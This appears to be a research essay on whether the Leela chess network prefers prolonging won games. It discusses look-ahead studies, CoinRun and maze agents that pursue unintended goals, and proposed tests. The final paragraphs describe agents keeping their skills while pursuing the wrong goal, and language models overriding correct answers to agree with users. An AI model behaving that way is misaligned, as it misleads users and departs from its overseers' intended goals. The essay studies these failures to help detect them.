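Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work to longer lines and found signs that the network considers up to the seventh move in a line, counting both sides' moves, though the signal for the seventh was weak. The network also seems to consider more than one line of play. Some of its components behave differently when checkmate is near, which is the closest these results come to distinguishing quick wins from slow ones. But a network can detect that mate is near without preferring to reach or avoid it.

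The network can also look ahead correctly and still choose a different move. Sandmann and colleagues studied puzzles where the network's middle layers favoured the winning move but its final output didn't. The network showed normal signs of look-ahead on these puzzles, and in 97.0% of them its value output rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move it chose. So the policy prior and the value output can favour different moves, much as the CoinRun agent kept running right while its critic favoured the wall. Such a network may not have a single goal. Leela's policy prior could favour long games even if its value output doesn't.

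These experiments on Leela concern which moves the network considers and how safe they are, and they don't test for a preference for longer games. The method that Sandmann and colleagues used to measure caution could be adapted for this. They calculated how much each move changed a quantity such as the safety of the king, then averaged the changes using the network's move probabilities. With a tablebase, the quantity could be the distance to mate, L:

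average change in L = Σ π(m) · [L(after m) − L(before)]

π(m) is the network's probability for move m, counting only winning moves. Researchers could compare this average with the one they would get by giving every winning move the same probability. A higher figure for the network would mean that its prior favours longer games more than arbitrary choice does. They could then look for activity that drives the difference, alter it and see whether the engine starts to finish sooner.

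A signal for game length inside Leela would be evidence of a preference only if changing it affected which of two equally good moves the engine chose. Finding the signal would not be enough, because a network with a moves-left head learns to predict game length and so must carry some information about it.

Langosco and colleagues did something similar in CoinRun, varying the coin and the end of the level separately to learn what the critic's value estimate depended on. Across 950 images from the game, the estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference.

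They used the same approach on agents in mazes, but studied the agents' behaviour rather than their internal activity. One agent, trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, still went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. Another agent, trained to find a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so its goal seemed to depend more on colour than on shape. Comparable tests for Leela would need positions where prolonging the game and playing safely require different moves, because cautious play often does both.

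### How self-play could create a taste for long games

The strongest form of the toying reading is that millions of games of self-play made prolonging the game attractive to Leela in itself, just as training made keys attractive to an agent that only needed chests. This doesn't require Leela to have learned cruelty from anyone, but prolonging the game would have had to correlate with success during training.

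Training can't have rewarded long games more than short ones overall. In every decisive game, one player gets +1 and the other gets −1 after the same number of moves, and a draw gives both 0, so the average reward across both players is 0 however long the game lasts. In CoinRun, by contrast, running right led to the reward on every level.

But prolonging the game can help the player who is losing. An opponent who still makes mistakes may make one on any extra move, and a game that reaches a move limit ends in a draw instead of a loss. The same network plays both sides, so it could learn to drag out games it is losing and carry the habit over to games it is winning. The reward wouldn't correct this as long as the delay didn't put the wins at risk. This seems the most plausible way for self-play to produce a real preference for long games.

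There are some reasons to doubt that it happened. The network's value output distinguishes won positions from lost ones, so the network has the information to play them differently. AlphaZero also resigned hopeless training games, which would have limited its practice in prolonging them. And the agents that Schmidt and colleagues trained only on wins, draws and losses didn't learn to hold out as long as possible in lost positions, though their game was tiny compared with chess.

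Researchers could test the idea by training two copies of an engine, one to resign lost games early and one to always play them out. If the habit of prolonging lost games carries over to winning ones, the second copy should take longer to win. Researchers would have to check that it hadn't just adapted to opponents that hold out longer.

Self-play could also lead an engine to prolong won games without giving it the goal of doing so. A 200-move game contains five times as many positions as a 40-move game. If training draws evenly from all recorded positions, the network gets much more practice at imitating the search in slow games than in quick ones. Caution could have a similar effect. Safe play helps a program that still makes mistakes, and it may persist after the program has become strong enough to finish quickly. Sandmann and colleagues explain their puzzles similarly, as caution that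 was sensible in training and carried over to positions where it was a hindrance.

Training weakly discourages delaying a win, because some delays end in a draw or a mistake. A preference for long games could survive this if it acted only when the win was safe. It would also have to be weak, since users report that a small bonus for shorter games reduces Leela's trolling. So self-play could have given Leela a slight preference for long games, but we don't need one to explain the delays, and nobody has shown the pattern of choices that would point to one.

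### Feelings, and goals in other agents

Even a clear preference for long games would not be evidence that Leela enjoys them. The CoinRun agent pursued its own aim of running right, even when this lost it reward and took it past the point that its own critic rated highest. But these findings give us no reason to think that it liked running right. A high MEG score would not be evidence of enjoyment either, because it depends only on how well a goal predicts what a system does.

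The harmless explanation for Leela's delays also doesn't mean that trained agents in general lack unintended goals. Indifference can explain the delays because the engine loses little or nothing by winning slowly, but it can't explain why an agent runs past the only coin in the level. That agent would have looked faultless if tested only on levels like those in training, where running to the end also got it the coin. Langosco and colleagues argue that such an agent can be more dangerous than one that simply fails in a new situation, because it keeps all its skills and uses them for the wrong goal.

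Sandmann and colleagues tested only chess networks, but they relate their findings to language models. They cite studies in which a language model's middle layers contained the correct answer but later layers replaced it, in some cases with one that agreed with the user. A model may therefore have abilities that don't appear in its normal output but could surface when it receives unusual or hostile inputs. To find unintended goals, researchers have to test agents in situations where the intended goal and its likely substitutes lead to different actions, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin.
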